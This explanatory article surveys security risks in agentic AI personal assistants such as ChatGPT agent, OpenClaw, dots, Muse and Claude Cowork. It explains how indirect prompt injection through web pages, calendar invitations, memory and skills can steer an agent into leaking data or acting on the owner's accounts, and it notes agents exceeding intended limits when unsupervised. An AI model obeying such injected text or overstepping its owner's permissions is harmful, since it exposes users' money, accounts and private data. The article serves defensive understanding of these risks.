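# Security risk categories across agentic AI personal assistants

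## What an agentic personal assistant is and what it can reach

An agentic personal assistant is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, files and devices. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Because the model can only produce text, the assistant also includes ordinary software that acts on the model's output by opening web pages, reading a mailbox, sending messages or running commands.

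By December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all offered at least one such assistant to the public. The security questions come from the access these products need. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Hed Kovetz, a co-founder of the security company Silverfort, welcomed the idea of handing over administrative work but did not trust the commercial products with email accounts, banking details or health records. Kovetz's concerns were that outsiders could take advantage of the assistant, or that it could go beyond its owner's instructions. A security company benefits from such worries, but OpenAI has the opposite incentive, and its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) names two similar risks of the product, manipulation by third parties and mistakes by the model.

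### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot answers questions and finds information, but leaves any action to the person. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to show how an agent differs. A chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can, at least in theory, read a coworker's message, work out what its owner might want to say and send the reply.

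A chatbot's bad output has little effect until someone believes the answer or copies out the draft. An agent can carry out some steps without a person. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged that because the agent acts directly, "successful attacks can have greater impact and pose higher risks".

Agency is deciding how to reach a goal, and autonomy is carrying out those decisions without human input. An assistant can have a lot of one and little of the other. At launch, ChatGPT agent chose between a text browser, a visual browser and a command line, but its user had to approve purchases and watch while it sent email. OpenAI's later assistants, called dots, have more autonomy. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help, although it can only read from the user's apps during that time.

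Some products now combine a chatbot and an agent. On 16 September 2026, Anthropic (2026) began making all the capabilities of its agent, Claude Cowork, available in any conversation with its chatbot, Claude. Users can ask a quick question or delegate a whole report without first choosing a mode, so they may not notice when Claude goes from answering to acting.

### The main products

Most of these assistants are managed, meaning they run under their provider's settings. A self-hosted assistant runs on the user's own machine under the user's settings, and OpenClaw is the prominent example.

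- **ChatGPT agent**, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, works on a virtual computer (a simulated machine in a data centre). OpenAI has since marked its launch post as outdated and points readers to newer products.
- **OpenClaw** is an open-source assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, originally as Clawdbot, and it runs locally on the user's computer. A second major version, which InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covered in September, changed its installation, memory, plugins and security.
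- **Claude Cowork**, from Anthropic, began in January 2026 as an agent that reads, changes and creates files on the user's computer, as described by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*. Its tasks have run in the cloud by default since July, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work*.
- **Muse**, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, runs on a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud that also holds the owner's data. Meta uses the name Muse for its language models as well.
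- **Dots**, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, each have a cloud computer of their own and can reach more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to the Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced.

Google's counterpart is Gemini Spark, which takes on longer tasks. In July 2026 Google opened it to AI Pro subscribers in the United States and to AI Ultra subscribers in most other countries, but not in the EEA, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). KrebsOnSecurity's *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes Claude and Microsoft's Copilot as more established assistants that can do many of the same things as OpenClaw.

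Where an assistant runs is a poor guide to what it can reach. A dot runs in the cloud but can work directly on its owner's laptop with permission. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* explains that the desktop version of Cowork can use local files and the local browser. Self-hosting an assistant does not necessarily keep data on servers the user controls. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* correctly objects that managed agents pass files and prompts through servers the user does not control, but a user who connects self-hosted OpenClaw to a commercial model such as Claude still sends the model's provider whatever text the model has to process.

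### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types "find a free evening next week and book a table for two". Before the model responds, the assistant's software combines this request with the provider's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. Tools are functions the assistant can call to act outside the model. The combined text may also include text from any skills the user has installed, which are packages of instructions or code that give an assistant new abilities. The model therefore reads text from the user, the provider and the developers of any included skills before the assistant accesses an outside account.

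The software may also add material from persistent memory, the information an assistant stores and reuses in later sessions. When planning a dinner, for example, it might recall that the user's partner is vegetarian. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises a nearly identical use, in which Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. The memory can come from a different setting. Claude's chat and Cowork have shared one memory since August 2026, by default on consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. Much of what an assistant stores will come from its owner's remarks. But if it also learns from the tasks it carries out, it can store a note that came from a stranger's email or a web page, and may use that note weeks later with no indication of its source.

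The model then writes a plan to check the calendar, pick an evening, look for restaurants, see which has a table and book it. No programmer fixed these steps in advance. To carry one out, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use, such as a calendar search from Monday to Friday after six o'clock. The surrounding software recognises this as a tool call, runs the tool and appends the result to the text. The model processes the longer text and writes the next step, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer. The plan needs no authority over any account, but it depends on everything the model has read so far, so a sentence in one tool's result can change which tool the model calls next.

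The calendar search goes through a connector, an authorised link between the assistant and an outside service. The assistant relies on the permission the user granted when linking the account, which commonly covers the whole calendar, not just the week of evenings being searched. Products differ in how much a connector allows. At launch, ChatGPT agent could use connectors to summarise an inbox or find free time slots, but the user had to log in through the agent's browser before it could act on those sites. Muse lets users choose whether it can only read their mail or also send it. A calendar can also contain text its owner didn't write, because invitations carry other people's titles and notes, and some calendar services accept invitations from anyone who knows the owner's address.

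To look for a restaurant, the assistant uses the open web. Reading a public page requires little authority, although the browser may still be logged in to other sites from earlier tasks. Web pages have the widest range of possible authors. A restaurant's page may include text from the restaurant, its customers and advertisers, and someone who has broken into the site could have added anything. A page can also contain hidden elements and metadata that a browser does not display to a human visitor but a model may still process.

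Booking the table requires more authority. The reservation site may require a login, and some restaurants take a deposit. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with saved passwords, and that Plus subscribers in the United States can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which generates a single-use card number. Meta also states that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. This prevents the password from being read out or copied, but anyone who steers the assistant can still use the account it opens. The restaurant and the booking platform supply the form, terms and confirmation that the assistant reads at this stage.

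To finish the job, the assistant might add the dinner to the calendar, email the other guest and save the restaurant's name in memory. It started with permission to look at a calendar, but in response to one sentence from its owner, it has now also spent money and written to another person in the owner's name.

### Commands and other text

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, a well-written program passes the name separately from the command, and the database treats it as a name whatever words it contains. A language model instead receives the user's request, the provider's instructions, the calendar entries and the restaurant reviews as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Developers insert markers that show where each part came from, and they train models to give the user's part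 priority. But the markers are also tokens, so they influence the model's output without strictly enforcing that priority. Developers can't solve this by training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's message, because people reasonably ask assistants to follow the directions in an email or the steps on a web page. The model has to infer from context which instructions to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by supplying text that the model follows as if it were a command. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the assistant reads. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to resist such text and added monitoring and confirmation requests. It described the result as a significant reduction in risk, so some risk remains.

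### Attack surface, blast radius and attack vector

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it. In the dinner example, these include calendar invitations, restaurant pages, reviews, the booking form, stored memories and the descriptions that come with add-on tools. The surface grows with every channel that carries text from other people. OpenClaw works through WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram, Signal, Discord and Microsoft Teams, and events on the web can trigger its actions, according to Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*. If a user lets it read group chats, every member of the group can write text that the model will read. By contrast, only a dot's owner can send it text messages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, so strangers have no direct way to reach it by text.

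Blast radius is how much damage a compromised assistant could do with the access it has. The dinner booking needs only a week of calendar entries and one website. If the assistant can also reach a mailbox, saved passwords and the files on a laptop, an attacker who takes control during the restaurant search can try to use any of them. But restricting access makes an assistant less useful. KrebsOnSecurity observes that owners get the most out of OpenClaw by giving it access to all their accounts and files.

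Attack surface and blast radius can change separately. When a dot works unasked, its connections are read-only. It reads the same mail and documents, so the same outside text reaches the model, but it can't send messages or change anything in those apps. Disconnecting an unneeded mailbox, the kind of step OpenAI recommended to users of ChatGPT agent, reduces both, because strangers' emails in that mailbox no longer reach the model and an attacker can no longer take the owner's emails through the assistant.

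An attack vector is the route by which an attack enters, not the harm it causes. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT agent describes one vector, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and two possible harms. The agent might send private data from a connector to the attacker or take a harmful action on a site where the user has logged in. A calendar invitation could carry the same instruction and lead to the same harms, so blocking one route does not rule them out. The route alone also gives little indication of how severe the harm will be, since that depends on what the assistant can reach once it has taken in the attacker's text.

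## Comparing capabilities level by level

What an attacker could do through an assistant depends on several separate features, such as how far ahead it plans, how much it remembers and whether it waits for approval. The security company Trend Micro rates these features one at a time using what it now calls the Digital Assistant Framework. *AI Assistants in the Future* (Ciancaglini, Gariuolo et al., 2024) introduced the framework as a matrix of numbered levels. Trend Micro has since used it to compare earlier versions of ChatGPT with ChatGPT agent, and ChatGPT agent with OpenClaw.

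The researchers wanted to track assistants over time and compare products on the same terms. They called the matrix a "virtual bill of materials" because they also wanted to use it to identify which capabilities an attack would need before it became practical. They rate each assistant as a single system, even if several AI agents share the work, because its user sees only one assistant.

### The three groups of capabilities

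The original framework covers ten capabilities. Three are user-perceived: they concern what the assistant appears able to do for its owner. Agency is the ability to make decisions and act on the user's behalf. Task complexity is how far the assistant could replace a phone or computer. The required mental shift is how much trust a person needs before using the assistant in a given way. Ciancaglini and colleagues acknowledge that this last item is not a capability of the assistant, since it describes the user.

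Four interaction capabilities concern how people use the assistant. Conversational complexity ranges from no conversation to starting a chat for purely social reasons. Input multimodality covers the media the assistant can take in, from typed text through natural speech and facial expressions to brain signals at the top level. Output multimodality covers the media it can produce, up to images laid over the user's view of the world. Ubiquity rises from a fixed device to a phone, then a wearable device and finally a brain-machine interface.

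The intrinsic capabilities are harder for a user to see. Planning and logical reasoning is the depth of the assistant's problem-solving. User knowledge is what it learns and retains about its owner, and ecosystem integration is how well it can use outside services.

Capabilities in the interaction group pose some security risk. For example, an assistant with an open microphone can record private conversations. But in both product comparisons, Trend Micro links the main risks to capabilities in the other two groups.

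### Separating autonomy from agency

The 2024 version used one scale for both agency and autonomy. Its lower levels described how much an assistant could do from one instruction, while its two highest levels depended on whether the user approved the actions. This made some assistants hard to place, such as one that works out an elaborate plan but asks permission at every step, or one that runs a simple fixed routine unsupervised.

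Trend Micro's *The Road to Agentic AI*, published in June 2025, defines agency and autonomy separately. Assistants such as Gemini showed agency when they chose the best way to draft an email, but lacked autonomy because they could not act without a request. In August, Gariuolo and Vosseler's *The Silent Leap* gave autonomy its own three-level scale. The framework now had eleven capabilities, and task complexity and mental shift each moved down a place. The label A2 therefore means task complexity in the 2024 article and autonomy in the later ones. Gariuolo and Vosseler did not publish a new agency scale at the same time, so the old agency levels 3 and 4 overlap with the autonomy scale.

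These are the seven scales that matter most for security, with their current labels:

| Capability | Levels |
|---|---|
| Agency (A1), 2024 scale | **0** only answers questions; **1** carries out single commands; **2** chains several actions from one command; **3** suggests a goal and the actions to reach it, subject to the user's approval; **4** acts in the user's interest without supervision |
| Autonomy (A2) | **0** acts only on the user's requests; **1** works under supervision and needs explicit confirmation; **2** manages tasks without oversight |
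| Task complexity (A3) | **1** gives scripted answers; **2** gives instructions but cannot act on them; **3** carries out some actions; **4** matches a single phone app; **5** combines the functions of several related apps; **6** replaces a whole phone or PC platform |
| Required mental shift (A4) | **1** the user listens to the assistant; **2** follows its instructions without checking them; **3** delegates basic actions; **4** delegates financial actions; **5** delegates actions for which the user is legally liable |
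| Planning and logical reasoning (C1) | **0** no reasoning; **1** basic queries; **2** one or two steps of inference; **3** planning in one domain; **4** planning across several domains at once; **5** learning new domains and reasoning within them; **6** discovering which new domains a task requires, then learning them |
| User knowledge (C2) | **0** retains nothing; **1** holds static settings such as language and location; **2** learns the user's habits over time; **3** knows the user's social circle; **4** works out things the user does not know |
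| Ecosystem integration (C3) | **0** no outside information; **1** access limited to one skill or fixed domain; **2** links data from several providers, or lets other software connect to it; **3** deals with other assistants or human staff; **4** finds and uses new services by itself |

The paper illustrates task complexity with a hotel booking. At level 2 the assistant explains how to book a room, and at level 3 it can check availability. At level 4 it handles the whole booking, including reminders and check-in, and at level 5 it also finds restaurants and adds up the cost of the trip. A chatbot becomes an agent at level 3, where it starts to act. For planning, the paper's example of level 3 is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go very well but does nothing else. Its example of level 4 user knowledge is a fitness band that detects an unknown heart condition.

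### Linking capabilities to threats

Ciancaglini and colleagues also used the matrix to mark the levels at which each of nine threats applies. Two involve malicious skills. In skill squatting, an attacker gives a skill a name that a voice assistant could confuse with a real one, such as "Howtel" for "Hotel". A trojan skill does something useful but secretly causes harm. Three more threats manipulate the information an assistant collects. Attackers can write pages that match the meaning of a likely search, corrupt the recommendations that circulate among a user's contacts, or feed false data through the services the assistant consults. The other four are fake avatars that pose as assistants in virtual worlds, malicious outside assistants, and two ways of using an assistant to deceive its own user.

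A threat can have both a minimum and a maximum level of agency at which it applies. In the paper's version of spear phishing, a compromised assistant mentions one of the user's real purchases and asks for payment details to fix a supposed problem. This requires some agency, but the paper predicts the attack where the assistant lacks authority to make payments on its own. Presumably an attacker who controlled an assistant with that authority would not need to ask the user for payment details.

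A product's level only loosely determines its list of threats. Ciancaglini, Gariuolo and colleagues (2025), in *CES 2025*, applied the framework to three products from that year's CES, a consumer electronics trade show. They rated both Panasonic's wellness coach, Umi, and Delta's travel concierge at level 2 for user knowledge, and cited that level as the reason for the threats they listed. Yet they listed seven threats for Umi and nine for the concierge. They did not explain why they added fake avatars and corrupted recommendations to the concierge's list.

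The 2024 article does not include prompt injection among the nine threats and mentions it only in the recommendations, as something that could disrupt a chain of planning. The later product comparisons treat it as a central risk and link it directly to the planning capability.

### From earlier ChatGPT to ChatGPT agent

When Ciancaglini and colleagues introduced the framework, they judged that ChatGPT and Google's forthcoming Astra were much better at conversation than Alexa or Siri, but still weak in reasoning and agency. The two assistants could not yet deal with several providers to carry out a complex plan, such as a full travel itinerary, but Ciancaglini and colleagues expected that to change soon. Eight months later, Gariuolo and Vosseler rated ChatGPT agent at task complexity level 5, for which the framework's example is a travel planner.

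They found that five capabilities had risen since earlier versions of ChatGPT, and they connected each rise to a risk.

| Capability | Earlier ChatGPT | ChatGPT agent | Risk the authors attach to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | An attacker could manipulate the agent's actions without the user noticing |
| Task complexity | 2 | 5 | Mistakes could be irreversible, such as deleting files or emailing the wrong person |
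| Planning and logical reasoning | 2 | 5 | Prompt injection and subtler manipulation could influence its decisions |
| User knowledge | 1 | 2 | A compromised agent could reveal what it has learned about the user |
| Ecosystem integration | 1 | 2 | A breach could expose data from connected accounts and logged-in websites |

ChatGPT agent's autonomy rating is unclear because it fits both level 0, which concerns who starts a task, and level 1, which concerns who approves its steps. The agent generally started work at the user's request and also asked for confirmation. Confirmation requests make manipulation easier to notice, but OpenAI trained the model to make them, and training does not guarantee that it always will. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and that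 it asked every time for financial transactions. Gariuolo and Vosseler warn that people who see many such requests may start approving them automatically.

The rise in task complexity depends partly on the choice of the chat assistant as the starting point. OpenAI built ChatGPT agent by combining two earlier products, and one of them, Operator, could already click, scroll and type on websites. The rise would probably have been smaller if measured from Operator. But ChatGPT agent combined these abilities with connectors and a command line, and OpenAI described its overall risk profile as higher.

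OpenAI says it trained its agent to refuse high-risk operations such as bank transfers. Gariuolo and Vosseler, who list OpenAI's safeguards against harmful actions, overstate this one when they write that the agent blocks such operations. In OpenAI's tests, the agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time. One version of Operator had refused 98% of the time.

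Even a model with shallow planning can follow injected instructions. Deeper planning mainly gives it more ways to act on them, and longer tasks expose it to more outside text. Gariuolo and Vosseler also worry that the agent is less predictable than earlier versions of ChatGPT, which followed simpler chains of reasoning, because it could behave in complex ways in new situations. They conclude that even OpenAI could not fully anticipate how attackers might exploit it.

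Their user knowledge rating conflicts with OpenAI's documentation. They describe the agent as learning continuously from its interactions and earlier ChatGPT as holding only static information. But OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch to prevent injected instructions from extracting data from it. The agent may therefore have retained less about its user than ordinary ChatGPT did.

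The agent could still reach a lot of private information through connected services. The paper's case for higher ecosystem integration is stronger. The agent could check a user's calendar, read recent emails for updates and suggest what to do next in one task. Cookies could also keep it logged in to websites between tasks until the user cleared them.

The comparison gives earlier ChatGPT and ChatGPT agent the same level for each of the other six capabilities. Agency is at level 2 and mental shift at level 3, where the user is willing to delegate basic actions. The mental shift rating is odd for earlier ChatGPT, because the comparison puts its task complexity at level 2, meaning it could only give instructions. The rating is also debatable for ChatGPT agent, which could complete a purchase once the user approved it, because willingness to delegate financial actions is level 4.

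### ChatGPT agent and OpenClaw

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* (February 2026) compares ChatGPT agent with OpenClaw. The text ranks OpenClaw relative to ChatGPT agent but gives no level numbers for OpenClaw.

OpenClaw and ChatGPT agent rank about equally in several categories. Both can decide how to pursue a goal, both are accessible from a phone, and both have the same level of user knowledge. OpenClaw ranks lower for conversational complexity and supported media because ChatGPT agent handles multimedia better. Trend Micro considers both vulnerable to prompt injection because they can plan across unfamiliar domains.

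OpenClaw ranks higher for autonomy because, unlike ChatGPT agent, it has no mandatory approval step. Once its user has set the goals and permissions, it can work with what Trend Micro calls full autonomy. Without supervision, the assistant might exceed its intended limits, and the user might not notice an error or an attack until it has caused damage.

The required mental shift is also higher, since people can let OpenClaw handle financial transactions. An attacker who compromised it could reach connected payment apps. Trend Micro's *Was OpenClaw über agentenbasierte Assistenten verrät*, the German version of the article, groups this risk with autonomy under agent manipulation. The scale measures what people are willing to delegate, so it is of little use for judging a particular installation, where the risk depends on whether the owner has given OpenClaw access to a payment account.

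OpenClaw is slightly higher for ecosystem integration, mainly because it can communicate with other agents, which recently led to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Trend Micro warns that OpenClaw could pass private information to other agents, including malicious ones. Malicious or compromised add-ons could also influence its behaviour or use its permissions to steal data. However, both products share much of the exposure. Each needs broad access to accounts and files, so one successful manipulation could spread across several connected services.

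OpenClaw and ChatGPT agent have equal ratings for user knowledge, but their memory differs. OpenClaw has persistent memory and can pursue a goal over many sessions, while ChatGPT agent typically works within one session. This description of ChatGPT agent is closer to OpenAI's system card than to Gariuolo and Vosseler's account of continuous learning. It also fits poorly with their level 2 rating for ChatGPT agent, which requires knowledge built up over time. An attacker who gains control of an assistant with persistent memory may find old conversations and preferences unrelated to the current task. Without persistent memory, the attacker can reach only the current session and whatever the assistant can fetch from connected accounts.

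Trend Micro concludes that OpenClaw amplifies the existing risks of agentic assistants, largely through its customisability, and does not create new categories of risk.

### Limits of the ratings

The levels are ordinal, so they rank capabilities but do not measure the distance between them. The autonomy scale stops at 2 and the planning scale at 6. ChatGPT agent's three-level rise in planning is therefore not three times as important as its one-level rise in autonomy. Gariuolo and Vosseler warn that small advances in autonomy, user knowledge and ecosystem integration can change the risks dramatically.

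Adding up the levels would be misleading for the same reason. OpenClaw's lower ratings for conversation and media would partly offset its higher rating for autonomy, even though weaker speech and image handling does not prevent an unauthorised payment. The framework is more informative when the ratings are kept separate, because readers can then see which capability makes a particular attack possible.

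The framework rates capabilities and leaves out most defences. Requiring user approval affects the autonomy level, but many other safeguards affect no level. For example, OpenAI used automated monitors to detect prompt injections and restricted the network requests that ChatGPT agent could make from its command line. The agent also paused on sensitive sites, such as email accounts, if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

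OpenAI's training against injected instructions had mixed results. In a test of its visual browser, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time, compared with 82% and 89% for two versions of Operator. But when an attack tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, the agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the better version of Operator. These tests covered the model without its other protections. A developer could improve such results considerably through training without changing any of the assistant's capability levels, so two assistants with identical profiles may differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

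The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement. Ciancaglini and colleagues rated the products at CES from public descriptions. They gave Umi level 0 for agency but allowed for level 1, depending on what taking actions "on the user's behalf" meant. They also gave alternative ratings for Bee, a wearable assistant that listens continuously, because one news report suggested it could also carry out basic actions. Gariuolo and Vosseler gave ChatGPT agent a single level for every capability, without expressing similar uncertainty. They described no test procedure and did not report whether independent raters would choose the same levels.

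Trend Micro has a commercial interest in these comparisons. It ends the OpenClaw article by explaining how its Vision One products address the risks it describes. A month later, it launched another product for overseeing autonomous agents with the press release *TrendAI™ Secures the OpenClaw-Driven AI Era* (2026). The company benefits if customers regard agents as dangerous, but its disagreements with OpenAI's documents do not all make agents look riskier. It made ChatGPT agent look riskier by overstating its memory and safer by describing bank transfers as blocked.

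Both comparisons are also out of date because they predate Muse, dots and OpenClaw's second major version, which changed the memory and security that were important in Trend Micro's assessment. Dots would be hard to place on the autonomy scale because they can look for work unasked, but have read-only access while doing so.

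## How far users can customise an assistant and its safeguards

Customisability is how far the user can change an assistant's permissions, tools, model and safeguards. OpenClaw leaves nearly all of these settings to its owner. The makers of managed assistants lock some of them, and in a workplace an administrator may control others. An attacker can exploit a loose setting regardless of who chose it, but who can tighten it depends on the product.

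The table below compares five assistants. Most entries come from the makers' own documents. The main source for Cowork's permissions is *Claude Cowork Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI that relies partly on Anthropic's documentation. The OpenClaw entries come from Trend Micro's February 2026 comparison, and the ChatGPT agent entries mostly describe the product at launch.

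| | OpenClaw | ChatGPT agent | Dots | Muse | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it runs** | The user's machine | A virtual computer in the cloud | A cloud computer for each dot; also the owner's laptop, with permission | A cloud virtual machine for each owner | The cloud by default; the desktop version can use local files and apps |
| **Who chooses the model** | The user | OpenAI | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic supplies it |
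| **Permissions at the start** | Whatever the user grants, with no enforced check | Reading through connectors; memory off | ChatGPT memory; read-only access to apps when working unasked | Services the user connects; mail can be read-only | Apps and folders the user approves; connectors have the user's full permissions |
| **Actions that need approval** | None by rule | Purchases and sending email | Purchases; others depend on the owner's settings | Sending mail, which the owner must allow | Using a new desktop app; deleting files |
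| **Blocked actions** | None by rule | The model usually refuses bank transfers | Changes to connected apps when working unasked | Reading real credentials | Using investment apps, by default |
| **Can the user switch safeguards off?** | Yes | Not stated for the agent; some ChatGPT workspaces can set apps to "Never ask" | The owner decides what a dot may do alone | Not stated; the agent itself cannot override the Sentinel | Granting a connector removes later approvals for its actions |

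Much of an assistant's resistance to injected instructions comes from its model's training. An OpenClaw owner can connect ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so two people with the same software and permissions may not be equally vulnerable to injection. OpenAI chose the model for dots, which launched on GPT-6 Astra, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. When a provider replaces a model, every user automatically gets the new one's strengths and weaknesses.

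Where the assistant runs can also vary within one product. Willison (2026) explains in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that OpenAI uses the name ChatGPT Work for both a cloud service and a desktop version that can read files and run programs on the user's computer. A mistaken command in the desktop version could damage the user's own files.

### Muse's isolated cell and Sentinel

*How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Meta vice president Sheasha (2026), describes a design that assumes the agent may already be under attack. Meta staff began using Muse in early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line, and let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned".

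Each owner's virtual machine has a browser, storage and enough computing power to compile code. It also holds the credentials for any connected services. Meta's phone and web apps connect to it directly.

Meta divides this machine into two parts. The agent's software, the owner's working files and all the tools the agent runs are in a container, a closed-off environment that Meta calls the runtime cell. The more sensitive data and the security software are outside the cell. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an unprivileged user's rights outside it. The cell has its own file system and virtual network connection, and the operating system blocks some low-level requests from programs inside it.

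Suppose Muse is looking for a restaurant and opens a page that contains an attacker's instruction. Separate models and classifiers, running outside the cell, check the main model's inputs and outputs for threats such as attempted prompt injections. If they miss the instruction and the main model follows it, the agent could damage files in the cell, but it has no access to the real credentials. Any action it attempts in the outside world must also pass through the Sentinel, a component that the agent cannot override.

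Muse can still use the accounts those credentials open, so an injected request to forward a message from a connected mailbox would rely on access Muse is permitted to use. To stop it, the classifiers or the Sentinel would have to detect that the message should not go to that address. Sheasha acknowledges that Muse will still make mistakes, but expects the safety systems to make them rarer and less harmful. Meta also pays outsiders to report failures, with up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

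Owners can customise Muse considerably within these limits. Muse can develop its own skills and write connectors for services that Meta does not support, if those services allow access by other software. Meta worked with each service provider on the initial connectors, but does not do so for connectors that Muse writes. These must still go through the Sentinel to reach the service.

Meta also plans a Confidential VM for Muse. In cloud computing, this usually means a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the company running the hardware cannot read it. A dedicated machine keeps each owner's data separate but does not by itself hide it from Meta. Encrypted memory would help hide it, although Muse also sends limited data out of the machine for the model to process. Encryption would do little against injected instructions, because the assistant has to read the text that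 contains them.

Meta also trains its models to be cautious. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta designed its Muse Wonder models to check with users before important actions. Meta still recommends human confirmation before any irreversible action. Ordinary software can enforce this by blocking the action until the user confirms it.

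### Custom Rules and app permissions at OpenAI

Owners of OpenAI's dots give them goals, define what they may do on their own and set preferences through Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A separate check runs before a dot acts, and OpenAI gives each dot its own cloud computer.

The separate check matters because an attacker's text could affect both what a model does and whether it asks permission first. Text that leads a dot to forward a document may also lead it to treat forwarding as routine. A separate check can catch this unless the text misleads the checker too. But the check can't make up for a rule that is too broad. If an owner lets a dot answer routine mail, the dot is also allowed to answer an attacker's message that looks routine.

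According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, and its owner can pause it at any time. Dots therefore start with access to personal information that OpenAI considered too risky to give ChatGPT agent at launch.

In a workplace, a feature may also be available unless the administrator opts out, as dots have been in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces since 18 November 2026. OpenAI was more cautious with the agent feature in its workspaces for regulated organisations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Regulated Workspace* (2026) says that customers may enable the feature, and warns that its access to the live web, connected apps and logged-in sessions increases risks such as prompt injection.

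ChatGPT also has app permissions, which determine when it can read from a connected account or act in it, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. They cannot expand the access granted by the account's provider or override a workspace's policies. Administrators separately control which members can use an app, as OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains. Where app permissions are available, they replace an earlier control for confirming actions. An administrator can apply the "Never ask" setting to a single app and, in some cases, to the whole workspace. An employee who sees no approval request therefore can't assume that ChatGPT has classified the action as harmless.

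OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers, but it has since changed what ChatGPT can do with money. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes plugins that let users review and confirm some financial transactions, such as asset trades, which the financial provider then carries out. OpenAI relies on the user's review in these cases, so it matters whether users read what they approve.

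### Cowork's per-app prompts

Claude Cowork can operate programs on the user's desktop, a capability called computer use, but the user must approve each application first. Cowork also needs approval to delete files and to work in a folder. By default it cannot use investment apps, and users can block other applications.

A per-app prompt controls which programs Claude can use, but not what it does in them. A user might approve a mail program so that Claude can find an invoice, but that program can also send mail. Computer use also has no sandbox, an enclosed environment that would limit the damage from a bad command. According to Adversa AI, commands run with all the privileges of the logged-in user. Muse's cell is designed to contain this kind of damage.

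Connectors and scheduled tasks require even fewer decisions from the user. Once the user links a service, Cowork has the user's full permissions in it and can post messages or edit documents without asking each time. The link also lasts indefinitely. Someone who connects Slack for one project in March may see no further request when a scheduled task posts a message in June. The approval may have been sensible in March, but the user could not have known then what Claude would read before posting.

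Adversa AI found that Anthropic's injection classifiers covered only the screenshots Claude takes during computer use, not text from connectors or local files. As a security vendor, Adversa AI benefits from finding such gaps, but it cites Anthropic's own safety guidance as evidence that there is no sandbox. Its profile is less reliable on where Cowork runs, because it assumes the user's desktop is the default, while Bonggolto reported that tasks have run in the cloud by default since July. The lack of a sandbox therefore mainly affects people who let Claude operate their own desktop.

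### OpenClaw without mandatory approval

OpenClaw has no mandatory approval step, and Trend Micro found that it enforces no security checks on the permissions an owner can grant. Owners can give it full access to the computer, set up authentication incorrectly or install skills that nobody has examined. Trend Micro considers OpenClaw unsuitable for casual use and recommends it only for people who know how to deploy it safely.

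Users who can remove an assistant's safeguards can also add their own. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally and secures them with sandboxing, automatic review and monitoring. It also gives these agents their own identities, which makes it possible to tell their actions apart from employees' actions. A careful owner could likewise run OpenClaw on a spare computer with a new email account and no payment details, which might be safer than using a managed assistant with access to their whole mailbox.

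However, few owners have OpenAI's expertise, and some organisations do not know that they are running OpenClaw. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had deployed it without approval from their IT department. OpenClaw's defaults may have changed since Trend Micro wrote, which was before the second major version.

### Consent fatigue

Asking for approval works only if the user makes a real decision each time. Users who see too many requests tend to approve them without assessing them, which is called consent fatigue. Darinor's security blog post *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) describes how a user can consider a prompt carefully on Monday and be approving it by reflex by Wednesday. The post attributes this to the design rather than laziness, because a person who makes the same judgement fifty times a day has almost no way to tell which request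 matters.

Researchers saw similar behaviour long before AI agents. A 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, covering 25.4 million browser security warnings, found that people clicked through 70.2% of one type of warning in Chrome. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites this figure and a 2020 review that found attention declines after two or three exposures.

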